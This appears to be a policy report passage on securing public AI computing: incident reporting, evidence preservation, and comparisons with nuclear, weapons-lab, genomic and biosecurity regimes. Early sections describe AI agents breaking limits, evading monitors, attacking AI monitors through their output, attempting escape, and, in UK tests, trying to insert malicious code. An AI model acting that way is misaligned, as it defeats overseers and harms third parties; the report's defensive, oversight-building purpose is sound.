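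The agencies recommend monitoring the model, the software that connects it to its tools, the host computer and the network to detect incidents. They also suggest canaries, which are decoys such as a fake password that no legitimate task would use. An agent that accesses one has almost certainly left its intended area. If a monitor is itself an AI model that reads the agent's output, operators should assume that the output could contain an attack on the monitor. TechRadar's piece objects that the four layers leave out the accounts and access tokens through which agents act. That criticism is fair for a shared cluster, where an agent with a researcher's credentials could reach several services. An agreement could add account activity to the list.

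After an incident, the operator should stop the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones and investigate whether they were involved. Isolating one machine may not be enough, because an agent can have work running on several connected services. Investigators can't rely on running the agent again to see what it did. AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, according to *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, ExecutiveGov's account of a May workshop.

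The operator then rebuilds the software from verified copies, fixes or reports the flaws the agent exploited, and checks that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. It can also replay the recorded actions to see whether the new controls would have caught them.

Recovery is harder when the incident happens during training, because the model may have learned from it. If an agent got a high score by breaking its limits, training will have adjusted its weights to make it more likely to do so again, and the operator should go back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour began. Penalising the agent each time a monitor catches it is risky because the agent can avoid the penalty either by respecting its limits or by evading the monitor, and the training program can't distinguish between the two. The agencies therefore call for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour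 nor makes it harder to detect.

### When the clock starts and who hears first

The affected party's wait has two parts:

total delay = time to detect + time to report

In the Medicare case, OpenAI learned of the access in August, between 44 and 74 days after it happened, and reported it between 10 and 40 days later, depending on the exact day it learned. Even if OpenAI had reported within 72 hours of learning, the Australian government would still have waited at least 44 days. A reporting deadline therefore also needs a duty to look for incidents, such as a review of every agent's outside connections within a week of each run.

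The reporting deadline should run from when anyone working for the operator, including a contractor, has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident. If it ran from confirmation, a slow investigation would delay the report. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm that Gemini was behind a breach in May. The first notice can be short and may turn out to be wrong, but it should give the time, the systems involved and whether the agents have stopped.

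The operator should notify outside victims first, because they can change their passwords and check their records while it is still investigating. The agencies count third parties as victims if an agent exploited their systems on the way to its final target. A sensible schedule would be to notify victims within 24 hours and the funding agency within 72, with a fuller report after 30 days. If the law requires a faster report, the legal deadline would apply instead.

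On a shared programme, the researcher, the university, the NAIRR operations centre and the company that supplied the agent might each assume that someone else had sent the notice. The agreement should make one party responsible for sending it. In most cases the best choice is the resource provider, which has the cluster's logs and can stop the job. The agent's supplier may hold other records on its own servers, so it should be required to preserve and share them. Participants at NIST's workshop also saw a need for stronger contract terms on notification and vendors' responsibilities.

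The agencies also invite operators to share details of control incidents with CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible. A funding agreement could require operators to share details of serious incidents with both bodies and to publish a summary once they have fixed the flaw.

### Near-misses

A control near-miss is an event that didn't become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The two can be hard to distinguish. In July tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, but the maintainer rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled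 some safeguards, so the 8% rate is weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

The attempt to insert code is better described as an incident than a near-miss, even if it harmed no one, because the agent had already acted outside its task against a real project. An agreement that required reports only of harmful incidents would not have covered any of the ten runs.

Near-misses show operators which controls are weak before harm occurs. But if every refused file request counted as one, the agency would receive thousands of useless reports. The agreement could define a near-miss as an event in which an agent got past at least one control and was stopped only by the last remaining control, by a person or by luck. Operators could report these events every quarter in a common form. Eurasia Review's article suggests recording the assignment, the boundary crossed, the evidence,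 the containment and the effects, which would let an agency compare cases from different clusters.

### What evidence to preserve

The October practices call for preserving model weights, intermediate checkpoints, the environment in which the agent ran, network logs, and rejected actions and tool calls, to the extent an investigation needs them. Rejected actions are easy to overlook, but 50 blocked attempts to reach an outside server by different routes suggest that the agent was trying to escape its environment, whereas a single attempt may be a mistake.

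Ordinary deletion rules, such as Oak Ridge's 30-day limit for sensitive projects, can destroy this evidence. If an event like the Medicare access happened on the last day of such a project and took as long to discover, the files would be gone at least two weeks before the discovery. An agreement should suspend deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident and require operators to keep basic agent logs for about a year, well beyond the four months that Google needed.

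The hospital researcher's logs might contain patient records, and keeping them longer gives a thief more time to steal them. The university can reduce the risk by keeping full logs inside the secure enclave and making investigators work there. Outside the enclave, it could keep only the time, account name and type of each action.

### Stopping and restarting a run

Many people should be able to stop an agent run but very few should be able to restart one, because a mistaken stop only wastes some computing time, while a mistaken restart can repeat the incident. The staff member on duty at the cluster should have the authority to stop agents immediately without asking the researcher, and the agreement should protect anyone who does so in good faith. Agents should stop automatically when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. The agencies recommend setting shutdown policies for both situations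 in advance.

The funding agency should also be able to order a stop, since an operator with a deadline may be reluctant to halt work. It shouldn't be the only party with that power, because agency officials may be unavailable when an incident occurs.

For a minor incident, the resource provider's head of security could approve the restart. If the agent reached an outside system or restricted weights, an agency official should also have to agree. Neither should be a member of the project. They would sign a statement of what went wrong, which checks the new controls passed and what risk remains. The agreement should require a decision within, say, five working days of receiving the test results, because a student could otherwise lose a whole three-month allocation while waiting.

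### Existing federal reporting duties

Several federal rules already require reports, but they were written for intrusions and data breaches.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FISMA and CISA's guidelines | Federal agencies, including for systems contractors run for them | One hour to CISA after the agency's security team identifies an incident; seven days to Congress for a major one |
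| DFARS 252.204-7012 | Defence contractors with protected defence information | 72 hours after discovery |
| HIPAA breach rule | Hospitals, insurers and their contractors | No later than 60 days after discovery, to the affected patients |
| CIRCIA | Certain critical-infrastructure organisations, once a final rule takes effect | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that a major incident has occurred; 24 hours after a ransom payment |

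Defence contractors send their reports to DC3, the Pentagon's cyber crime centre. The defence clause also requires them to keep images of affected systems for at least 90 days, a useful precedent for the evidence terms above. The Vanguard USA mentions a proposed Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's big AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

The reporting duty in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) depends on a final rule from CISA, which proposed the rule in 2024. In a statement in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, a page for credit union regulators, CISA describes the rule as still in development and says more consultation is critical to balancing its costs and benefits. An agency should check whether CISA has finished the rule before relying on it, and should set its own reporting deadline in the meantime.

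Even a finished rule would leave gaps, because CIRCIA concerns cyber incidents at covered organisations. An agent that sends false information to the police or makes an unauthorised payment may not cause a cyber incident. FISMA defines incidents broadly enough to include violations of security and acceptable-use policies, so an agent's exceeding its limits on a Department of Energy supercomputer might well qualify. The same conduct on a university cluster outside FISMA might trigger no federal duty unless the funding agreement created one.

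### False alarms, lost computing time and legal exposure

The detector described earlier would wrongly flag about 1,000 jobs a year on a busy cluster. Checking them at 20 minutes each would take one person about two months, which is a lot for a small university team. But the reporting deadline need not start running until someone has reasonable grounds to believe an alert. Canaries produce few false alarms because legitimate jobs don't need to access them. The agreement could apply the full set of duties only to projects whose agents are highly capable or have access to restricted data. Other projects would only have to report actual breaches.

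Lost computing time depends mostly on how much an operator has to stop. At the Institute for Progress figure of $11,250 per chip per year, 20 false alarms that each stopped a 10,000-chip cluster for two hours would waste about $514,000. If each stopped only one 64-chip job for the same time, the waste would be about $3,300. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that an operator who can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend far too much. Better logs and a separate identity for each agent would therefore help investigators and save computing time. In a serious incident, the operator may still have to stop everything, and the lost computing time is then justified.

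The hardest objection to answer is that a candid report can help a victim sue. *Research Questions*, from a 2021 workshop on learning from cyber incidents, identifies liability as an obstacle to sharing data. The National Law Review expects the October practices, though voluntary, to become a benchmark for whether an operator behaved reasonably. It also notes that they do not address legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court.

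An agreement can make reporting an incident less risky by asking for facts in the first notice and leaving questions of fault to a separate investigation directed by a lawyer. It can state that a notice is not an admission of liability, and the agency can keep commercial details confidential as far as public records law allows. The agreement can't prevent a victim from suing, and it probably shouldn't try, because the victim may have suffered a real loss. Congress could protect the act of reporting without removing liability for the underlying harm, as it did in CIRCIA, which bars lawsuits based solely on the submission of a required report.

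## How other high-risk computing is controlled

AI training raises problems that the government has faced before with reactor controls, weapons codes, exported supercomputers and patients' genomes. This section compares six regimes by the harm they are meant to prevent, who sets the rules, what an operator must show before starting, who inspects, and what happens after a breach. One of the regimes is British, and another has largely lapsed.

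### Reactor controls at nuclear power plants

An attacker who tampered with the computers that run or protect a reactor might cause a release of radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors, and section 73.54 of its regulations requires licensees to provide "high assurance" of protection against cyberattacks up to the design-basis threat, according to NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010). The design-basis threat is the NRC's description of the attacker a plant must be able to withstand, and each of RAND's levels is based on a similar description. According to a summary by Pawar, Lawrence and colleagues, the rule covers safety, security and emergency functions, and any support system that could disrupt them.

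The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves each nuclear plant's cybersecurity plan. *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, the rule printed in eCFR, required plants already licensed to submit theirs by 23 November 2009. The NRC's guide describes a network with five security levels, in which the most protected levels can send data out through one-way devices but can't receive any. An engineer in the office could read a reactor's temperature but couldn't send the reactor a command. Operators must evaluate changes to protected systems before installing them. NRC inspectors check the work, and the agency can fine a plant or order it to shut down.

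There is little public evidence on how well the rule works, but it is fairly encouraging. In January 2003, before the rule, a computer worm entered the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection and disabled a safety display for almost five hours. The reactor was already shut down. In 2017 hackers whom American prosecutors later linked to Russian intelligence got into the business network of the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas, with no reported effect on the reactor's controls. The separation is meant to produce that result, but one case can't prove that it always will.

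The industry's main complaint is that the rule covers too much equipment. In June 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, asked the NRC to limit the rule to equipment tied more closely to core damage or sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC refused, in a decision published seven years later (NRC, 2021). Newer plants licensed under Part 53 of the regulations can choose a more flexible programme, which is scaled to the possible consequences of an attack and requires "reasonable" instead of "high" assurance (CustomsMobile, *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*). The NRC published guidance for that option, *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, in March 2026.

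A public AI programme could adopt the approved plan and the scaling of controls to consequences, but not the review of every software change. If 200 researchers each changed their code three times a day and each review took two hours, a cluster would need 150 full-time reviewers. Reviewing every change would still be practical for firmware, the scheduler and the monitoring tools, which change much less often.

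The one-way devices at power plants block incoming commands but let temperature readings leave. In that direction, they would not stop model weights from leaving a cluster. Reversing them would keep the weights in and still let datasets enter, but researchers would then have to carry their results out on approved drives.

A reactor also has a defined safe state, in which the chain reaction has stopped and cooling continues. Operators can stop a training run even more easily. Stopping the run may be enough when an agent misbehaves, but it does not help if a thief has already copied the weights.

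### Classified computing at the weapons laboratories

The codes that simulate nuclear explosions are among the most sensitive assets of the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Like AI model weights, these codes are files that a thief can copy without removing the original.

DOE sets the rules under the Atomic Energy Act and government-wide rules for national security systems. Users generally need a Q clearance, which involves an extensive background investigation, and a work-related need for the particular information. Each classified system runs on a separate network, and a federal official must authorise it before it handles secrets. An independent office within DOE inspects the laboratories. After a breach, DOE can fine the contractor and withdraw people's clearances, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

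The laboratories' scientists change simulation codes all the time on isolated machines, so isolating a training cluster need not mean freezing its software, though the programmers would have to work inside the isolated network. A new supercomputer often runs unclassified science first, while the manufacturer's engineers still have easy access, and then moves to the classified network. A frontier training site could use the same sequence to find faults before it held any valuable weights.

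These controls have begun to apply to AI models. In January 2025, Los Alamos announced that it would run an OpenAI reasoning model on its Venado supercomputer for national security research.

Strict rules have not prevented serious security failures, and the best-known failures involved insiders. In the 1990s Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, moved weapons codes from the classified network to an unclassified one and copied them onto portable tapes. The laboratory didn't find out for years. Lee pleaded guilty to one charge in 2000, and investigators never found several of the tapes. In 2006 police on a drug call found classified documents and a portable drive in the home of a woman who had worked for a Los Alamos subcontractor. DOE proposed fines totaling $3.3 million against the laboratory's former and current operators.

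False alarms were expensive too. In July 2004 Los Alamos stopped nearly all its work because two classified disks seemed to be missing. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed and that someone had only made labels for them. Estimates of the cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million.

These cases support removing portable drives wherever possible and keeping an accurate list of every copy of restricted weights. The full regime would suit a small number of federal sites at SL5. It would be a poor fit for shared research computing, because most users have no clearance and the programme expects them to publish.

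### Security plans for exported supercomputers

In the 1980s and 1990s, U.S. officials worried that foreign buyers would use American supercomputers to design nuclear weapons or break codes. The Commerce Department licensed the sales, and other departments reviewed sensitive cases. For some buyers, approval depended on a security plan covering the machine's use throughout its working life.

A security plan for an exported supercomputer could restrict the machine to approved work, name the people who could use it, and ban moving or reselling it without permission. The buyer had to guard the machine, keep logs of its use and accept inspections by American officials or the manufacturer. When India wanted a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, the United States approved a less powerful model than India had requested and attached safeguards. India also set up a centre to develop its own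 supercomputers, and the centre produced its first machine in 1991. Controls can therefore encourage a buyer to build its own machines, which no security plan would cover.

These safeguards could also fail when a computer was sold without a licence, because officials had not reviewed the sale and no plan for inspections or usage logs existed. In 1996 and 1997, Russian nuclear weapons laboratories obtained IBM and Silicon Graphics computers without the required licences. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and was fined $8.5 million.

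Washington relaxed the system mainly because ordinary computers reached the speeds it was controlling. Officials measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For civilian buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia, the licensing threshold rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002, doubling about every 15 months. Buyers could also get high performance by connecting many small computers that needed no licence. Congress's auditors concluded in December 2000 that the system was ineffective. By 2002, few sales needed a security plan.

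Several of the old conditions would work well in an agreement for AI computing. An approved purpose, a list of users, usage logs and a right to inspect would help an agency notice when a project had changed. The old threshold shows how a fixed compute limit in a contract could become outdated. If a limit on AI training had to double every 15 months to keep covering only the most advanced work, it would be 256 times higher after ten years.

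The greatest difference is what the user can take away. A weapons designer who runs many simulations has to keep returning to the supercomputer, so an inspector can stop the work by cutting off access. Someone who trains a model may need the large cluster only once, and the cluster's security plan doesn't cover the finished weights after they are moved elsewhere.

### Genomic data and the models trained on it

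The National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps collections of people's genomes that researchers need approval to use. *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, cites warnings from intelligence agencies that foreign governments could use such data for surveillance or coercion. The data can also reveal private facts about the participants and their relatives.

Researchers apply for a dataset, describe their project and sign an agreement. NIH (2024) also requires them to attest that their institution meets SP 800-171, NIST's standard for protecting sensitive government information on outside systems. According to the University of Maryland, Baltimore, this requirement has applied to new and renewed agreements since 25 January 2025, whether or not NIH funds the researcher. The second revision of SP 800-171 has 110 requirements, and the third has 97.

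An institution can begin work before it meets all the security requirements. CASC's *NIST SP 800-171* (2025), a guide from an association of academic computing centres, reports that NIH accepts a security plan with dates for meeting the remaining ones. NIH does not set a common deadline. It tells institutions to fix problems "without unreasonable delay", based on the risk, according to the University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices* (2025). This lets research continue, but an institution's attestation may include measures it has planned but not yet completed.

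By July 2018 NIH had approved 42,292 requests for data and identified 38 violations, or about 0.1%, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. GAO reports that the cases confirmed between 2018 and 2024, which included compromised servers and access by unapproved people, came from researchers' progress updates, their own reports or whistleblowers. NIH did not proactively audit whether users had encrypted the data or taken other required measures, so the true rate could be considerably higher.

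NIH can respond better once it knows of a problem, because it records who downloaded what. Users must report a violation within 24 hours of identifying it. In one case, a dataset included data from someone who had withdrawn from the study. NIH asked all 49 users who had downloaded it to destroy their copies and confirmed that they had done so, according to NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018). A programme that gave restricted weights to vetted researchers could keep the same kind of record, though a recall would still depend on the recipients' honesty.

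Keeping the data on a central platform avoids most downloads, but the operator must still control access and the remaining downloads. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, audited the data centre of All of Us, an NIH programme that aims to enrol at least a million people. It found weaknesses in NIH's oversight of access and repairs, and NIH agreed with all five recommendations. Digital Health Insights reports that the auditors could start a forbidden download by ticking a box confirming that they understood the policy. The centre's software couldn't automatically distinguish harmless results from participants' detailed records. On an AI cluster, it would be similarly hard to distinguish a permitted results file from one with weights hidden inside it.

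NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats the weights of a generative model trained on controlled genomic data as a derivative of that data. Researchers may share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep it after the project closes, though they can ask to renew an expiring project. NIH describes these limits as a temporary pause while it considers longer-term rules.

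If the hospital researcher added genomes from an NIH repository to her patient records, the limits would cover her model too. She could not publish the weights, and she might have to delete a useful model when her project ends. That is a heavy burden if the model never reproduces anyone's data, and the leak test suggested earlier would be a fairer way to decide whether the limits should apply.

Large universities can afford compliance, but it is much harder for small ones. A survey cited by CASC found that institutions with less than $100 million in research spending paid about $20,000 for computing, preparation and training, while larger ones paid about $213,000. These figures exclude new supercomputers and major upgrades. CASC warns that a fully isolated system could cost millions of dollars a year. More than half of CASC's members upgraded an existing environment built for health data.

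Independent checking is cheap by comparison. CASC cites federal estimates that a larger centre would spend $48,827 on a three-year self-assessment or $117,768 on an outside assessment. The outside assessment therefore adds about $23,000 a year, roughly the cost of two H100 chips at the Institute for Progress rate.

SP 800-171 fits supercomputers badly, as do NIST's ordinary baselines. NIH (2025) drafted a policy that would set common rules for participants' data. In response, CASC (2026) asked NIH to explore using NIST's supercomputer overlay to show how large machines can comply. CASC reads the draft as applying SP 800-171 from the moment researchers produce certain data. The standard requires escorting visitors, which would be unworkable in a clinic where staff collect research data while treating patients.

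### Britain's Cyber Assessment Framework

The Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, specifies outcomes for an organisation to achieve, whereas SP 800-171 specifies measures to put in place. The CAF mainly addresses disruption of essential services such as power, water and hospitals. Assessors compare the organisation with descriptions of good and bad practice to judge whether it has achieved each outcome. A profile sets the outcomes that a given type of organisation needs to achieve.

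This approach suits unusual machines. For example, an assessor can accept a private network in place of encryption between accelerators if the operator shows that the network gives enough protection. But two assessors may disagree, and a university can't satisfy the framework just by buying a product. CAF has no penalties of its own, so a regulator or funding body has to decide what follows from a poor result.

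The University of Bristol is applying CAF to Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer with 5,448 accelerators. It cost £225 million and supported about 1,000 projects with more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Its users include academics and the government's AI Security Institute, so it has to be easy to use and secure enough for some government work. That makes it the nearest foreign equivalent to a large NAIRR machine.

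The grant for Isambard-AI defines who counts as an authorised user and gives the public funder discretion over access (Williams and Alam, 2024, *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*). The engineers used the zones in NIST's guide and added a separate one for security monitoring (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024, *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*). No administrator has rights over every service. Access certificates expire after a short time, an outside company monitors for threats around the clock, and people outside the Isambard team can cut off a user or the whole login service.

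The login system solves one problem from the section on users, because researchers sign in through their home university and a postdoc's login fails once the university removes his account. American programmes could adopt this login method without adopting CAF. Alam and colleagues designed and deployed their system in less than six months, but they report that the zones can confuse people and may become harder to manage as the service grows.

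Evidence on results is limited. In 2024 Alam and colleagues planned an independent assessment of Isambard-AI against CAF's baseline profile. TechInformed later mentioned penetration tests and "a full cyber assessment", but that doesn't establish whether the system met the profile. A Bristol speaker was scheduled to describe adopting the framework at NIST's July 2026 workshop. In January 2025 the National Audit Office reported that independent CAF reviews of 58 critical British government systems had found significant gaps. The reviews didn't make those systems secure, but they gave ministers better evidence than departments' self-assessments.

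### Funding rules for hazardous biology

The federal rules on dangerous biological research are the closest precedent for an AI safety condition in a grant, and they are now changing. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaced a 2024 policy on hazardous research.

The new federal policy on high-risk life science research bars funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which is work that makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment, and that could have serious consequences for society. Research that might produce such a result can be funded only after review. The policy also bars funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or by listed institutions and people abroad. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science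 Research*, notes that the policy is based on the possible consequences of research rather than on a limited list of pathogens, as the old framework was.

The review works as follows:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project could be dangerous and attests to the answer in writing. The university certifies the application.
2. If the answer may be yes, the researcher and a university committee weigh the risks and benefits.
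3. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan to prevent dangerous results.
4. A single national review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides.
5. The university committee checks the funded project at least once a year.

If the work later seems to meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. After a violation, a researcher or university can lose current funding and become ineligible for life sciences funding for up to five years.

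Much of this system was not yet in place in autumn 2026. The national review body was due by 18 October, and agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to universities. University committees and new award terms are due by 16 January 2027. An earlier executive order, signed in May 2025, suspends federally funded research that might be dangerous until agencies issue their guidance and the review system is in place. Researchers whose projects stopped when the President signed that order could therefore wait at least 20 months to resume.

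The rules have changed so often that the changes are themselves a burden. In June 2025, while the government was revising its policy, the University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2025) warned researchers that NIH had rescinded an earlier notice. Some infectious disease experts also fear that the new restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). It is too early to judge whether the policy has prevented any dangerous work.

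The policy would not cover most of the virology project from earlier sections. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including building models or designing new biological agents, unless a listed entity is involved. It would apply if the team proposed to make one of those agents in a laboratory. The White House's science office is to convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but for now an agency that funds the training run would have to write its own safety condition.

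The review process would be a good starting point for that condition. The national body may audit up to 25% of "no" answers at random each year, whereas NIH has relied on people to report violations involving genomic data. If auditors checked a quarter of the answers and recognised every false one, they would have a 68% chance of catching someone who filed one false answer a year for four years (1 − 0.75⁴). A similar audit of 900 AI projects would require 225 checks, or about one person's working year if each took a day.

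Other parts would need to change. A biologist can often predict what an experiment might do to a virus, but an AI team would have to back its declaration with the checkpoint tests described earlier. A 90-day review would take up a quarter of a 12-month computing allocation, so most AI projects would need a faster route.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Harm feared | Who sets the rule | What operators must show first | Who inspects | After a breach |
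|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant controls | Release of radiation | NRC | An approved cybersecurity plan | NRC | Fines or an order to shut down |
| Classified laboratory computing | Theft of weapons secrets | DOE and the rules for national security systems | Cleared users and federal authorisation of the system | An independent DOE office | Lost clearances, fines on contractors, prosecution |
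| Exported supercomputers (largely lapsed) | Weapons design and codebreaking | Commerce Department | A licence and, for some buyers, a security plan | American officials or the manufacturer | Fines, prosecution, refusal of later licences |
| Controlled genomic data | Loss of privacy, foreign surveillance or coercion | NIH | An approved project and an attestation to SP 800-171, possibly with gaps still to fix | Mostly the institutions themselves | Notice within 24 hours, destruction of copies |
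| UK Cyber Assessment Framework | Disruption of essential services | National Cyber Security Centre writes it; regulators and funders apply it | Depends on the regulator or funder | Independent assessors in some programmes | Depends on the regulator or funder |
| Hazardous biology grants (partly in operation) | Outbreaks and other serious harm to society | White House and funding agencies | A written attestation and, for risky work, outside review | University committees, with random federal audits | Work stops, notice within 24 hours, loss of funding for up to five years |

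## Writing requirements into agreements and checking compliance

A nuclear plant has to follow the NRC's security rules because it can't run without the NRC's licence. No federal agency licenses AI training, and nothing obliges a university or company to adopt the draft SL5 standard or the October practices on incidents. A public programme can still impose such rules as conditions on the money, machine time or land it supplies.

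### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The usual method is to name the standard in an agreement and require the other party to follow it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The wording has to be exact. "The operator shall follow NIST guidance" is almost useless, because NIST has published hundreds of documents, many of which contain recommendations rather than requirements. A workable condition for a university cluster would name the final version of NIST's supercomputer overlay and list the machines it applies to. It would also set the values the overlay leaves open, such as how soon a departing student loses access, and state what evidence the university must produce and when.

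Standards change during a five-year award. An agreement that applies new editions automatically commits the university to costs it can't foresee, but requirements tied to one edition slowly go out of date. A reasonable compromise is for a new edition to apply a year after publication unless the university shows that it can't afford the change.

An agreement binds only the parties that sign it, so the university must pass the terms on to any company that stores its data or maintains its machines. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, now requires this for some AI products. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), GSA contractors must pass certain duties on to subcontractors that handle government data, and the contractors remain responsible even when another company controls the model. The clause covers purchases of language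 models, not rented accelerators, but a computing programme could copy the approach.

GSA narrowed the March draft of its AI contract clause in June and again in September, after criticism from industry. According to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), the agency then applied the clause to new solicitations from 19 October through a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from the ordinary procurement rules while formal rulemaking continues.

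What the government can do after signing depends on the type of agreement.

| Instrument | Typical use | What the government can inspect | What it can change | How it can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | NSF money for a university's cluster | Records connected with the award | Extra conditions if the university breaks the terms; other changes usually need consent or a new instalment | Withhold payments, then suspend or terminate |
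| Cooperative agreement | A large shared facility whose funder takes part in the work | The same records, plus plans and progress reviews | Plans and milestones, where the agreement reserves approval to the agency | As for a grant |
| Procurement contract | An agency rents accelerators for its own use | Whatever the contract specifies | Many traditional contracts let the agency order changes and pay for them; commercial services usually need both sides' consent | For breach, or for the government's convenience |
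| Land lease | A private data centre at a site like Paducah | Whatever the lease specifies | Very little, unless the lease reserves the right | For the breaches that the lease lists, usually after time to fix them |
| Authorisation to operate | A DOE supercomputer | Anything relevant to the system's risk | The responsible official can add conditions at any time | The official withdraws the authorisation and the system must stop |

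The government has the least room to correct a mistake in a lease, which may run for decades. A grant is easier to adjust because the agency usually pays in installments. The general rules for federal grants already require recipients to take reasonable cybersecurity measures, but a university and the agency could disagree about what is reasonable.

A President can also start the process with an order that agencies carry out through their contracts with companies. Under a 2025 order on "unbiased AI", the White House budget office told agencies what to require of language models, and the Pentagon then gave its buyers standard contract wording. Contractors have 15 business days to answer a written notice of an apparent violation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. The Pentagon treats compliance as a material term, so a contractor that refuses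 to correct a violation is in breach. The order covers the neutrality of a model's answers, but the same steps would work for securing its weights.

### What Executive Order 14141 asked of companies

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. The order required the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centres (Federal Register, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, 2025).

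Security first came up in the bidding. Section 4(e) required the departments to ask applicants to describe the training they planned to do and to propose laboratory security measures, including rules on who and what could enter. The selection criteria in section 4(g) included an applicant's safety and security measures, its ability to carry them out, its management structure and its plans for commercialising model weights. The order set no minimum for any of these, so a company with mediocre security could still have won on its financing and energy plans.

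The lease terms were in section 4(h), and section 4(i) added rules on hardware.

| Subject | What the order required | What the lease would still have had to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory security | Follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, covering equipment, data and model weights | Which standards, since the Commerce Department had yet to identify them |
| Computing hardware | Meet heightened safeguards, including suitable FedRAMP High standards, with penalties for violations | The size of the penalties |
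| Chip supply | Buy an "appropriate share" of advanced chips made in the United States, or carry out an approved plan to qualify such chips | What share was appropriate |
| Investors | Report who finances the site and the models that run there, and limit the role of anyone the departments object to on security grounds | How soon to report a new investor |
| Model evaluation | Sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, on joint research and evaluation of models developed, modified, run or stored at the site | When to test, with what access, and what follows from a bad result |
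| National security | Take part in regular assessments of models developed there, and offer the government access on terms no worse than market rates | How often, and for which models |

These terms covered far more than the general wording of the Genesis order. They listed model weights as property to protect, and they applied to models that a tenant only stored or ran, which a rule about training would leave out. But a large commercial site could host thousands of models, far more than CAISI could test, so the lease would also have needed to state when a model had to be tested.

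Companies would also have bid without knowing the most expensive security requirement, the hardware rules. The departments were to choose winners by 30 June 2025, but the Pentagon had until January 2026 to issue those rules, which the Energy Department would then copy as far as the law allowed. A lease can cover rules issued after signing by binding the tenant to them up to a stated cost, above which the two sides negotiate.

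### The revocation and the later sites

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before the hardware rules were due. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318, is mainly meant to speed up construction. It covers permits, environmental reviews, financial support and the use of federal land for projects such as those that add more than 100 megawatts of electrical load or commit at least $500 million in capital. It has no equivalent of the revoked order's terms on model weights or model evaluation. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same day, recommended technical standards for high-security AI data centres, but the recommendation isn't binding on tenants.

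The Energy Department named its four sites a day later, so the duties in section 4(h) did not apply when it approached developers. It can still ask for the same protections because a landowner can set the terms of its leases. For example, the vague condition in the Savannah River agreement would need a named standard, an evaluator and a consequence for a bad result.

The next President can withdraw an executive order's instructions to agencies in a day, but a signed lease is much harder to undo. If the Energy Department had completed a lease under the old order, the tenant's duties would normally have outlasted the order. Anyone who wants security terms to last through a change of government should therefore write them into the lease, in enough detail that nobody needs to consult the policy behind them.

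### Section 1513 and the White House accord

Congress has gone further for the Pentagon in Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The section directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires and then to require contractors to follow it. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), defines those systems to include their source code, training data and model weights, and covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host them.

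The framework must cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting. It must draw on NIST's publications and extend the Pentagon's existing rules for contractors. Requirements must be proportionate to the risk, and the strictest must give protection similar to that of national security systems. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of these requirements against the risk of slowing AI development.

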